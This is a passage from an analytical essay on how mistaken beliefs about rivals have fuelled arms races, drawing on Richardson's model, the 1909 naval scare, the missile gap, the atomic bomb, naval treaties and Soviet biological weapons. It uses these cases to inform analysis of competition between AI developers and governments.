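In the AI race experiment with people, the prize was worth £2, and participants could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee. Such small sums may make people careless or adventurous, but the theory can still apply, because multiplying every payoff by a million leaves the critical belief unchanged. The relative sizes of the payoffs matter more, and a state that fears conquest may need far more trust than a participant who might miss a bonus.

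Anonymous players also know nothing about each other and can't talk, so they have to rely on their general view of strangers. Governments have intelligence reports, diplomats and a shared history, which may calm their fears or justify them. We therefore can't use the proportion of people who press a red button to estimate how often states attack first. But the button experiments do show that fear can cause people to attack when nobody would gain from it.

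Organisations also make decisions about AI. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier findings that belonging to a group activates greed. If that holds for boards and cabinets, experiments with individuals will understate how often a company or government would defect against a rival it trusted.

In the AI-race experiment, a setback hurt only the winner who suffered it, so a careful player was safe from a reckless rival's accidents, whereas a serious AI accident might harm everyone. Suppose that in the 60% treatment any setback wiped out both players' earnings. A player who held back alone would average 2.2 points instead of 5.4, and two players who raced would average 10.9 each instead of 27.2. The critical belief would fall from 68% to 46%, because a player would gain less by racing against a reckless rival. The lower threshold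 applies only if both sides believe that the danger is shared. A company that thinks its own safeguards will work, or that an accident would hurt only the firm that caused it, still faces the higher one.

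## Arms races driven by wrong estimates of a rival

Historians can often compare what a government expected of its rival, as recorded in archives, with later evidence of what the rival was doing. Britain in 1909, and the United States during the Second World War and again around 1960, armed against threats they had greatly overestimated.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the model's place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. If countries A and B have x and y units of arms, the equations are

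dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which one country's arsenal grows. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, which *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* treats as mutual fear. The numbers a and b, which Richardson called "fatigue", measure how much a country's existing arms slow its buying of more. The constants g and h are grievances, which would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed rival.

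The race settles at a steady level if ab is greater than kl, because fatigue then outweighs fear. If kl is greater and both sides have grievances, arms grow without limit. For example, if a and b are 1, g and h are 10, and k and l are 0.5, each side stops at 20 units. Each would stop at 10 if neither reacted to the other, so mutual reaction accounts for half the arms.

A third country can make a stable arms race unstable. Suppose each of three countries has a fatigue of 1 and reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them alone would reach a steady level. With all three, each country's total reaction is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, so the race escalates without limit.

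Richardson said his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They contain no expectations, but a wrong estimate is easy to add. For example, A might always think B has 10 more units than B has, while both sides have fatigue of 1 and grievances of 10.

| Strength of reaction (k and l) | Each side's arms without the error | Rise in B's real arms caused by A's error |
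| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 33.3 | 9.6 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 42.6 |

When reactions are weak, B's arms barely change and A's estimate stays wrong. Strong reactions leave B with far more arms than A first estimated. But in all four cases, both sides return to their original levels if A corrects its estimate.

A temporary error can start a lasting arms race if the countries react strongly to each other's arms, even if they feel goodwill toward each other. Let k and l be 1.5, and let g and h be −10, so that goodwill pulls arms down. The two sides then disarm if their combined arms start below 40 units, and race if they start above 40. Suppose each starts with 15 units. With accurate estimates, both disarm. If A overestimates B's arms by 10 units, A arms, B soon responds, and their combined arms pass 40 in about ten months, if time is measured in years. After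 that, the race continues even if A discovers its mistake.

### What the statistical tests find

Some governments have openly followed a rule of this kind. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two largest combined. It is harder to establish whether countries in general react to each other's arms.

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Their spending grew exponentially, as it would in an unstable race. But Smith points out that spending would also grow this way if each country's armed forces and arms industry pushed it up regardless of what the rival did, or if both countries were reacting to a third. Different causes would produce the same data, which economists call an identification problem.

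Later researchers used yearly figures to test whether a country's spending responds to its rival's. Smith reports that most surveys of this work, including one he wrote with Dunne in 2007, find limited evidence of a stable relationship. India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. The best predictor of a country's arms is usually its own arms the year before.

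That finding would appear if arms races came mainly from within each country, but also if each country were moving slowly towards a target set by its rival's strength. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who held the first view. Senghaas called the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and blamed the self-centred demands of national armaments policy. The results also depend on the choice of exchange rates, time lags and measures of arms, and Smith warns that researchers can keep adjusting these until they confirm what they already believed.

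Another reason weak statistical results don't prove that rivals ignore each other is that the data record what a rival had, while governments respond to what they think it has or will soon have. If a government builds hundreds of missiles because it expects its rival to have 500, and the rival has four, the data will show almost no reaction. Testing this explanation requires the government's estimates of its rival.

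### The naval scare of 1909

By 1908, Britain and Germany were competing to build dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship. Britain ordered two that year, while a new German law provided for four capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) a year for the next four years. In October, the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany had already placed contracts for two ships that it was not due to order until April 1909.

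Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* uses Admiralty records to show that other sources supported the report. Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms company Vickers, visited Danzig early in 1909. When a shipyard there refused to admit him, he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work on a battleship's keel had begun. He also reported that the arms manufacturer Krupp was buying large amounts of nickel, which armour plate requires.

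The Admiralty had known for years that German shipyards and gun factories were expanding, but it had not been greatly alarmed, because Germany's ability to build more ships did not mean it planned to. Now the Admiralty thought it had evidence of such a plan, and it assumed that ships started early would be finished early.

| German dreadnoughts and battle cruisers by spring 1912 | Number |
| --- | --- |
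| Expected under the published programme | 13 |
| Feared by the Admiralty | 17 |
| Admiralty's worst case | 21 |
| Actual | 10 |

Britain expected to have 18 dreadnoughts. The Admiralty asked for six new ships, and the ministers who wanted to save money, led by David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, offered four. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", the government ordered eight.

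At the end of March 1909, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, admitted that his office had promised the two contracts early. He said the aim was to get a better price, that the Danzig yard had started work to avoid dismissing its workers, and that he expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date. Neither ship entered service early. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, while the British director of naval intelligence had thought little more than two years might be enough. Seligmann suggests that the Admiralty knew how efficient the German factories were but not how much armour deliveries and naval bureaucracy delayed construction.

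The Admiralty had probably heard the innocent explanation before the scare began. The previous attaché, Philip Dumas, claimed to have told it in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to provide work during a depression. Ten days after meeting Dumas, Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, gave almost the same explanation in a letter. But Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships early, so when the Admiralty learned that he had, it stopped trusting his assurances about delivery dates. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". The new attaché also took the Danzig yard's refusal to admit him as a sign of guilt, much as leaders do in the spiral model.

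The British clearly expected Germany to accelerate its shipbuilding, and Seligmann makes a good case that this expectation led them to act. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had been appointed to restrain its spending and risked his career by demanding more. The admirals gave the same reasons in private letters as in public.

Arms manufacturers also favoured building. According to *"Economist" Reminiscent*, *The Economist* complained in 1912 that regular panics had become part of the arms trade's success. H. H. Mulliner, who managed an arms company, had supplied warnings about Krupp since 1906. The Admiralty distrusted him because he stood to profit, and it checked his claims against its own sources. Arms manufacturers therefore probably did not invent the scare, though they helped make people receptive to it.

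The final decision is harder to explain by fear of secret German building. The government had justified four of the eight ships by the possibility that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts instead of 13. In a question recorded in Hansard (1911), the official record of Parliament, Robert Harcourt asked why the government had gone ahead with those four in July 1909, after McKenna had publicly amended his forecast. McKenna postponed his answer to a later debate. By July 1909, Italy and Austria-Hungary were also planning dreadnoughts, which gave Britain another reason to build.

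The scare fails the four-part test because Germany didn't secretly accelerate its shipbuilding, as Britain feared, either before the British order or in response to it. Germany kept to the rate of four ships a year set in its 1908 law. Britain's mistaken belief made the race more expensive.

The belief that Germany was competing with Britain at sea, however, was correct. 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race* describes the German navy laws of 1898 and 1900 as part of a plan to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. Germany adopted its 1908 law while Britain was cutting naval construction, so British restraint had not led Germany to hold back. Ambition explains the German programme better than fear does, although German leaders also feared a sudden British attack on their fleet.

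Germany expanded its plans again in 1912, after the Agadir crisis over Morocco had increased its hostility to Britain. That crisis explains the timing better than the British order three years earlier. By 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. The British response won the race. 1914-1918-online concludes that the race was decided almost as soon as it started, though it left lasting distrust, and German leaders' fear of losing their place as a world power contributed to the risks they took in July 1914.

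### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. A year after the test, an American intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Like the Admiralty's figures for German shipyards, these were estimates of what Soviet industry could produce if it tried. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

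John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles, a supposed shortfall that became known as the missile gap. Estimates of the Soviet force had already fallen by then, but the intelligence agencies still disagreed widely. The gap was actually in America's favour. In September 1961, a National Intelligence Estimate that drew on new photographs from Corona reconnaissance satellites put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, and later accounts usually give a figure of about four.

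The United States kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union then expanded its force rapidly, passing the American number of ICBMs around 1969 and reaching about 1,500 by 1972.

This sequence looks like a self-fulfilling belief, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, came close to describing it as one. In a speech in September 1967, he said that the United States had no evidence in 1961 that the Soviet Union planned a large missile force, but expanded its own arsenal because it couldn't be sure. He added that with better information it would not have needed such a large arsenal. He argued that each side's plans influenced the other's, and that even a cautious build-up would provoke a reaction.

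The decisions McNamara blamed on uncertainty also had domestic causes. President Dwight Eisenhower had started the main missile programmes before Kennedy took office. Kennedy had promised to strengthen American forces, the air force wanted as many as 3,000 of the new Minuteman missiles, and cutting the programme sharply would have meant a fight with Congress. Kennedy first expanded the programmes in March 1961, when the missile gap was still in dispute, but most of the missiles entered service after the satellites had shown there was no gap.

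Correcting the estimate did not stop the build-up. Either domestic pressure was driving much of it by then, or the fear had shifted from the missiles the Soviet Union had to those it might build later. These explanations are hard to separate, because an air force that wants more missiles has a reason to emphasise what a rival might do.

It is also uncertain whether the Soviet Union would otherwise have held back. In 1958 it decided against deploying large numbers of its first ICBM, which was huge, slow to fuel and easy to destroy on its launch pad. Soviet engineers were already working on better missiles. The decision shows that no crash programme was under way, but it does not show that Soviet leaders would have been content with a few dozen missiles in 1970.

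There is better evidence that Soviet leaders responded to American arming. In July 1961, Khrushchev suspended planned cuts to the army and announced a rise of about a third in military spending, citing Western increases. But he was also in the middle of a crisis over Berlin, which would have been a reason to arm anyway.

The most common alternative explanation for the later missile build-up is the Cuban crisis of October 1962, in which the Soviet Union had to withdraw missiles from Cuba. But the crisis may have been partly a reaction to America's lead in long-range missiles. Khrushchev wanted a quick way to offset that lead, as well as to protect Cuba from an American invasion. If the lead helped cause the crisis, and the crisis persuaded Soviet leaders to build, then the false estimate of 1958 contributed to both the crisis and the build-up. The argument fails if any of these links is wrong,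 and nobody knows how large the Soviet force would have been without the crisis.

The missile gap meets the first condition of the test because American officials expected the Soviet Union to race. That expectation was only part of the reason for the American build-up, and the Soviet response is fairly well documented. However, the Soviet Union would not have remained content with a small force even without the American build-up, which probably made the Soviet build-up larger or faster rather than causing it.

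### Whether the Soviet Union would have built anyway

Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Jimmy Carter, gave the best-known version of the opposite view when he told Congress in 1979, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." If he was right, the Soviet Union was committed to building arms whatever the United States did, and Americans who feared this were correct.

A country can learn whether its rival is committed to racing or building out of fear only by holding back itself, and Brown could cite some American restraint. The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967, and its military spending fell as it withdrew from Vietnam, while Soviet forces kept growing. American officials had not foreseen this growth. In 1965, McNamara said that the Soviet Union had decided it had lost the race in numbers and was not trying to catch up. His estimate was as wrong as the earlier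 belief in a missile gap, but it underestimated the Soviet buildup instead of overestimating it.

But the United States only partly held back in the 1970s. From 1970, it fitted many of its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and it roughly doubled its strategic warheads over the decade. A Soviet planner who counted warheads rather than missiles or dollars would have seen no pause. Major weapons systems also take years to design and build, so much of what the Soviet Union deployed in the early 1970s followed from decisions made in the 1960s, when American forces were growing quickly.

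The later record also doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had built fewer missiles in 1961. The American build-up and the Cuban crisis could have committed the Soviet Union to the race, and by the time Brown spoke, its design bureaus, factories and missile forces had their own reasons to continue. Brown's remark is good evidence against expecting a quick Soviet response to modest American cuts, but weaker evidence that the first false estimate did no harm.

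### The German bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard. The letter warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many of the refugee scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had worked with the leading German physicists and thought them capable of building a bomb first.

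Germany did have a head start, but it didn't build on it. Early in 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. In June, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the project with the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and it continued on a small scale. The German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which a team in Chicago managed in December 1942. The United States went on to spend about $2 billion on its bomb project.

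In November 1944, members of Alsos, an American mission sent to investigate German science, found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. They concluded from the papers that Germany had no bomb and was not close to making one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted more proof, and Alsos kept searching for German scientists and uranium until the following spring.

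The discovery that Germany had abandoned its bomb project came close to an experiment, because it changed what scientists believed about their rival while their own project was under way. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he had joined the work out of fear of a German bomb. Hardly anyone followed him. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place in July.

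By then the project had other purposes. Declassified minutes show that in May 1943 a committee overseeing it had already discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet, partly because Japan was less likely than Germany to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. In March 1945, James Byrnes, a senior official, warned Roosevelt that the project would face a relentless investigation if it failed after costing so much. Some officials also expected the bomb to strengthen America's position against the Soviet Union, and many scientists simply wanted to know whether it would work.

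Fear of Germany therefore explains the start of the project much better than its continuation. The original fear was reasonable. If only Germany had built nuclear weapons, the Allies might have lost the war, so even a modest chance of a German bomb justified a programme in 1941.

On the four-part test, the Americans expected Germany to build a bomb, and that expectation led them to start their own programme. Germany abandoned its attempt in 1942 for its own reasons, so the expectation was false from then on. Germany didn't respond to the American programme because the work was secret and Germany didn't know how far it had gone. The British secretly recorded captured German physicists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and the transcripts show the physicists' astonishment at the news of Hiroshima in August 1945.

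In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Joseph Stalin that the sudden absence of fission research from Western journals suggested secret work on a bomb. Soviet spies were already supplying details of the British and American programmes, and Stalin's government ordered research to resume that September. The project stayed small until August 1945, when, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put it under a committee with sweeping powers. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

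American fear of Germany had therefore helped to bring about a Soviet nuclear programme. This was not a self-fulfilling belief about the Soviet Union, because the United States had not started its project to counter an expected Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union might still have pursued a bomb if the Americans had stopped at the end of 1944. Its scientists had studied fission since before the German invasion, and Stalin already knew that a bomb was probably feasible. But the American bomb turned a modest Soviet research project into an urgent one, and the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists a design that they knew would work.

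## Arms races that were halted, and restraint that was exploited

Three years after the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were in another naval race. They distrusted each other much as Britain had distrusted Germany in 1909, but this time they agreed to stop. Rivals later also held back in nuclear testing and deployments, sometimes without formal verification. With biological weapons, one side stopped and the other used the opportunity to get ahead.

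### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1916, Congress approved ten battleships and six battle cruisers. Japan planned eight of each, and Britain ordered four huge battle cruisers in 1921. Arms control seemed unlikely, as Costlow (2022) notes, and the US Senate had just refused to join the League of Nations. But in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing a ten-year halt to construction. According to CIMSEC, a maritime security centre, this shocked the other delegates. He also named the ships he wanted each country to scrap, including 30 of America's own.

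Five powers signed the treaty in February 1922. It set these limits on total tonnage:

| Power | Battleships and battle cruisers | Aircraft carriers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The battleship limits were below existing levels, so most signatories scrapped large numbers of ships, according to a U.S. Navy history page.

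The treaty provided for no inspectors, but foreigners could count the battleships it limited, because each took about three years to build and few shipyards were big enough to build one. Each government also had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship and when it finished one. To stop arguments about weight, the treaty defined a "standard" tonnage that left out fuel.

Japan wanted a limit of 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. Its planners thought that 70%, but not 60%, would be enough to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables and knew that it would settle for 60%. Japan accepted that figure, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines, Guam or Hong Kong, which made it harder for either to attack Japan. France asked for 350,000 tons and accepted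 half that only after the others stopped pressing for limits on its cruisers and submarines.

All three leading naval powers wanted to save money. The navy took nearly a third of the Japanese government's spending in 1921, Britain was in debt, and Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships it had approved. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, knew that American industry could outbuild Japan's. An unlimited race would probably have left Japan with a fleet less than 60% the size of America's, so it had little to gain by defecting.

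The diplomats also tried to make war less likely before they limited weapons. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* describes the American aim as improving relations in the Far East to reduce "a specific expectancy of war in the Pacific" and so make arms limits possible. Separate treaties replaced Britain's alliance with Japan and set common rules for dealing with China.

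France and Italy had too few ships to upset the balance in the Pacific, so the three leading powers had to trust only one another. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 used earlier, each power would have had to be 82% sure that each of the other two would hold back. Because ships took so long to build, less trust was needed. A navy that wrongly trusted its rivals would see their new ships on the slipway and could start its own, so it would fall behind for a while but probably not lose a war. If the payoff for holding back alone were 1.5 instead of 0, each power would need to be only 58% sure of each of the others.

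### Competition in cruisers

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* points out that the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The treaty only capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at eight inches. Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard and competed to build cruisers of that size.

A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop the race to build cruisers. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, the United States wanted fewer and larger ones, and France and Italy stayed away. In London in 1930, the three leading powers agreed that the United States could have 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. France and Italy did not accept these limits. The treaty therefore allowed the three powers to build more if construction by a country outside the limits threatened them, so that such construction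 didn't have to end the whole agreement.

Japan's Myōkō-class and Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the treaty's weight limit by roughly a tenth or more, which nobody could tell by looking at them. The British discovered that one Italian ship, the *Gorizia*, was overweight when it needed repairs in their dock at Gibraltar in 1936. Cheating on this scale made a navy's ships somewhat better but did not give it control of the sea.

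The competition in cruisers cost much less than the battleship race it replaced. The United States, Britain and Japan laid down no battleships between the end of 1922 and the start of 1937.

### Japan's withdrawal

Many Japanese officers had never accepted the 60% ratio. They expected the United States to use its larger fleet to force Japan out of China. The government caused an outcry when it signed the London treaty against the wishes of the naval general staff, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi. The following year, the Japanese army seized Manchuria.

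American restraint did not reassure these officers. Until 1934, the United States built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, while Japan built nearly all of its share. In 1934, Japan demanded the same limit as the United States and Britain. Both refused, and in December Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. When Japan's delegates walked out of a further conference in London on 15 January 1936, the *Los Angeles Times* wrote, "So now for a naval race!" According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were calm about the walkout because they were confident of winning any race that followed.

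Japan then built the *Yamato*, nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed, and hid it behind screens. The United States responded on a far larger scale, especially after France fell in 1940. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet would shrink from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944, which became an argument for going to war soon.

Japan had left the treaty to escape naval inferiority, but it then fell much further behind the United States. Japanese officers' fear of an overwhelming American fleet was close to self-fulfilling, because the withdrawal helped bring that fleet about. But the United States would have kept a larger fleet than Japan under the treaty too, and the war in Europe was another reason for it to build. Japan's ambitions in China also explain its withdrawal at least as well as fear does.

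### Kennedy's initiatives in 1963

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a government could reverse an arms race by taking a small conciliatory step, inviting its rival to match it, and taking a bigger step if the rival did. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* notes that if the rival did not respond, the government could undo such steps without major harm to its security. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay from the debate over this idea, points out that the arms race itself had grown out of unilateral steps, as each side reacted to what it knew or suspected about the other.

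On 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming American broadcasts. Khrushchev then announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. In August, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. Russia Matters, a Harvard website, reports that the governments consulted informally about these initiatives but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

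Kennedy had good reason to be suspicious. The Soviet Union had joined an informal halt to testing in 1958, then ended it in September 1961 with a series of explosions that included the largest ever. But anyone could detect a large atmospheric test within days, and the United States could then resume its own. Both countries had also finished large test series in late 1962, so neither gave up much by pausing.

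The sociologist Amitai Etzioni analysed these exchanges in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) and found that the Soviet Union reciprocated. He thought the process slowed that autumn partly because its success was raising Western hopes faster than the administration wanted. West Germany also objected, and an election was approaching. The Belfer Center adds that Etzioni missed later steps under President Lyndon Johnson, when the two sides also made matching cuts to defence budgets and to the production of material for bombs.

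Khrushchev had reasons to improve relations whatever Kennedy did, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments and he was quarrelling with China. The episode was therefore not a controlled test of Kennedy's initiatives. The build-up of missiles also continued after tension eased. The initiatives are better evidence that suspicious rivals can exchange limited concessions than that such concessions end arms races.

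### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. The Soviet government had learned of the plan only hours before the speech, and most of the American measures did not depend on a Soviet response. Gorbachev announced similar measures on 5 October. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, reports that the American stockpile fell by 50% between 1990 and 1994.

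The day after the speech, crews taxied bombers away from the alert areas at all 11 Strategic Air Command bases, leaving no American bomber on alert for the first time in over 30 years (Koch, 2012). This first step was visible, but warheads in storage were much harder to check. The initiatives included no inspections, and American officials later disputed whether Russia had kept all its promises.

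Neither side needed to trust the other much, because the weapons had become a burden. According to NTI, a study for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery because it was expensive, trouble-prone and largely obsolete. The attempted coup against Gorbachev in August had also convinced Bush that Soviet instability was dangerous. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, find that Moscow responded positively for reasons similar to Washington's. Each government would probably have wanted to withdraw many of these weapons even if it expected the other to keep its own, so their expectations mattered less than they had in 1922.

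### Argentina and Brazil

In the late 1970s, Argentina and Brazil both had military governments and secret uranium enrichment projects, and both rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Either could have taken the other's enrichment project as a reason to build a bomb. Instead, they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the following year.

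Elected presidents then opened their countries' most sensitive sites to each other. Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina showed José Sarney of Brazil the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Sarney invited Alfonsín to the Brazilian navy's plant the next year. In 1991, the two countries created a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects sites in both countries.

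Mutual inspection gave each country direct evidence of what the other was doing, but it began after relations had already been improving for years. It is also unclear how close the two were to an arms race. Both wanted nuclear technology for prestige and independence, and neither is known to have decided to build a bomb because of the other. The inspections probably did more to keep suspicion from growing than to stop a race already under way.

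### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a treaty that would ban research on such weapons and allow on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The two countries signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, which eventually had 40 to 50 facilities and could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to.

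Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet scientists for a 2012 history of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the scientists all had to attend briefings where officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them the United States was still developing biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's slides in CISSM (2013), the KGB never presented any evidence for this claim.

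In August 1972, the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. The conversion had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial. Even an empty laboratory would not have proved that the weapons work had stopped, because Soviet officials could claim that it had moved to universities and private companies. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, concluded from a talk by Leitenberg that some Soviet officials may also have assumed the Americans would cheat because they would have done so themselves.

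The United States had encouraged this suspicion. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent claim that the American programme was continuing in secret. Officials at the National Security Council learned of the deception in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. Wellerstein asks how anyone could have withdrawn the lie, since a correction would have looked like another deception.

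Accounts differ on how much the deception mattered, even when they are based on the same research. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes the 2012 history as suggesting that the deception may have led to the massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the book more cautiously, saying the deception may have reinforced an existing belief. Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He found no mention of it in the available Central Committee documents, and none of the people interviewed had heard of it. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, and Zilinskas says the scientists had no access to top-level decisions. The lack of any mention in these sources is therefore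 weak evidence that the deception had no effect, though there is no direct evidence that it had one.

Other motives for the expansion are better documented. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for modern biology, and knew party leaders were more likely to pay for a weapon than for new medicines. The armed forces were eager for any new Western technology, and the programme seemed easy to keep secret. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the United States had given up its biological weapons, but may not have told those below them.

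CISSM lists the end of the American programme among the Soviet motives, because it gave the Soviets a chance to gain a one-sided advantage. Soviet officials who knew that America had stopped could therefore support their own programme to gain that advantage, while others could support it because they feared America was cheating. If both groups were influential, correcting the false belief would not have been enough to stop the expansion.

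The Soviet belief that the United States was cheating was mistaken, and it never became true because the United States knew too little about the secret Soviet build-up to respond to it. The 2012 history, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". The first major defector reached Britain only in October 1989. Even then, the United States did not rearm. It had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones, so it joined Britain in pressing the Soviet government privately, on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. An open Soviet build-up in the 1970s might have led the United States to restart its own programme.

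Secrecy also helped preserve the mistake. Mutual inspections were the best way to find out whether the Americans were hiding laboratories, but the Soviet government could not safely propose them because it was hiding its own. Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence never located a secret American site. Yet in May 1990, a senior Soviet official still assured Gorbachev in a memorandum that the United States had such a programme too.

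### Why some restraint held

| Case | Main parties | Could rivals see cheating? | How quickly could a party reverse its restraint? | Gain from cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battleships, 1922 | five | yes, while ships were under construction | in about three years | large, unless rivals responded in time |
| Nuclear testing, 1963 | two | yes, in the atmosphere | within months | modest |
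| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | two | partly | quickly for bombers, slowly for destroyed warheads | small |
| Argentina and Brazil | two | yes, after inspections began | over several years | uncertain |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | two | hardly at all | in about a year, with factories ready | large in the eyes of Soviet planners |

Restraint held in 1991 even though cheating was hard to detect, because there was little to gain by it. In 1922, there was more to gain from a new battleship, but no navy could build one unnoticed. Biological weapons programs were hard to detect, and the Soviet Union, at least, expected to gain a lot from one. The United States saw much less value in these weapons, so it could renounce them without knowing whether the Soviet Union would do the same.

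The effect of reversibility is less clear. Bush could take bombers off alert at little risk because crews could ready them again within hours, but for the same reason the step revealed little about his long-term intentions. Scrapping a battleship was a greater commitment and therefore more reassuring. The number of parties mattered less than the theory suggests it might. Five powers kept to the battleship limits for over a decade, although the same number never agreed on cruisers.

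Five cases are too few to separate these effects, and they are not a random sample. Historians study arms races because they were expensive or ended in war. If two governments privately decide not to start one, there may be no treaty or crisis for historians to notice. Counting only famous races therefore makes suspicion look more dangerous than it is.

Counting only treaties has the opposite effect. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little beyond what they would have done anyway. The withdrawals of 1991 partly fit that description. Successful cheating also looks like compliance until someone discovers it. A historian in 1978 might reasonably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success,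 although the Soviet Union had been expanding its biological weapons program for six years.

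## Which game AI developers and governments are playing

Soviet planners who wanted a one-sided advantage in biological weapons had a reason to build them even if they believed the United States had stopped. Whether reassurance could slow AI developers and governments likewise depends on their payoffs. Researchers who have modelled the competition disagree about those payoffs, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much the winner gains and how much racing endangers everyone.

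### What a country gains by accelerating

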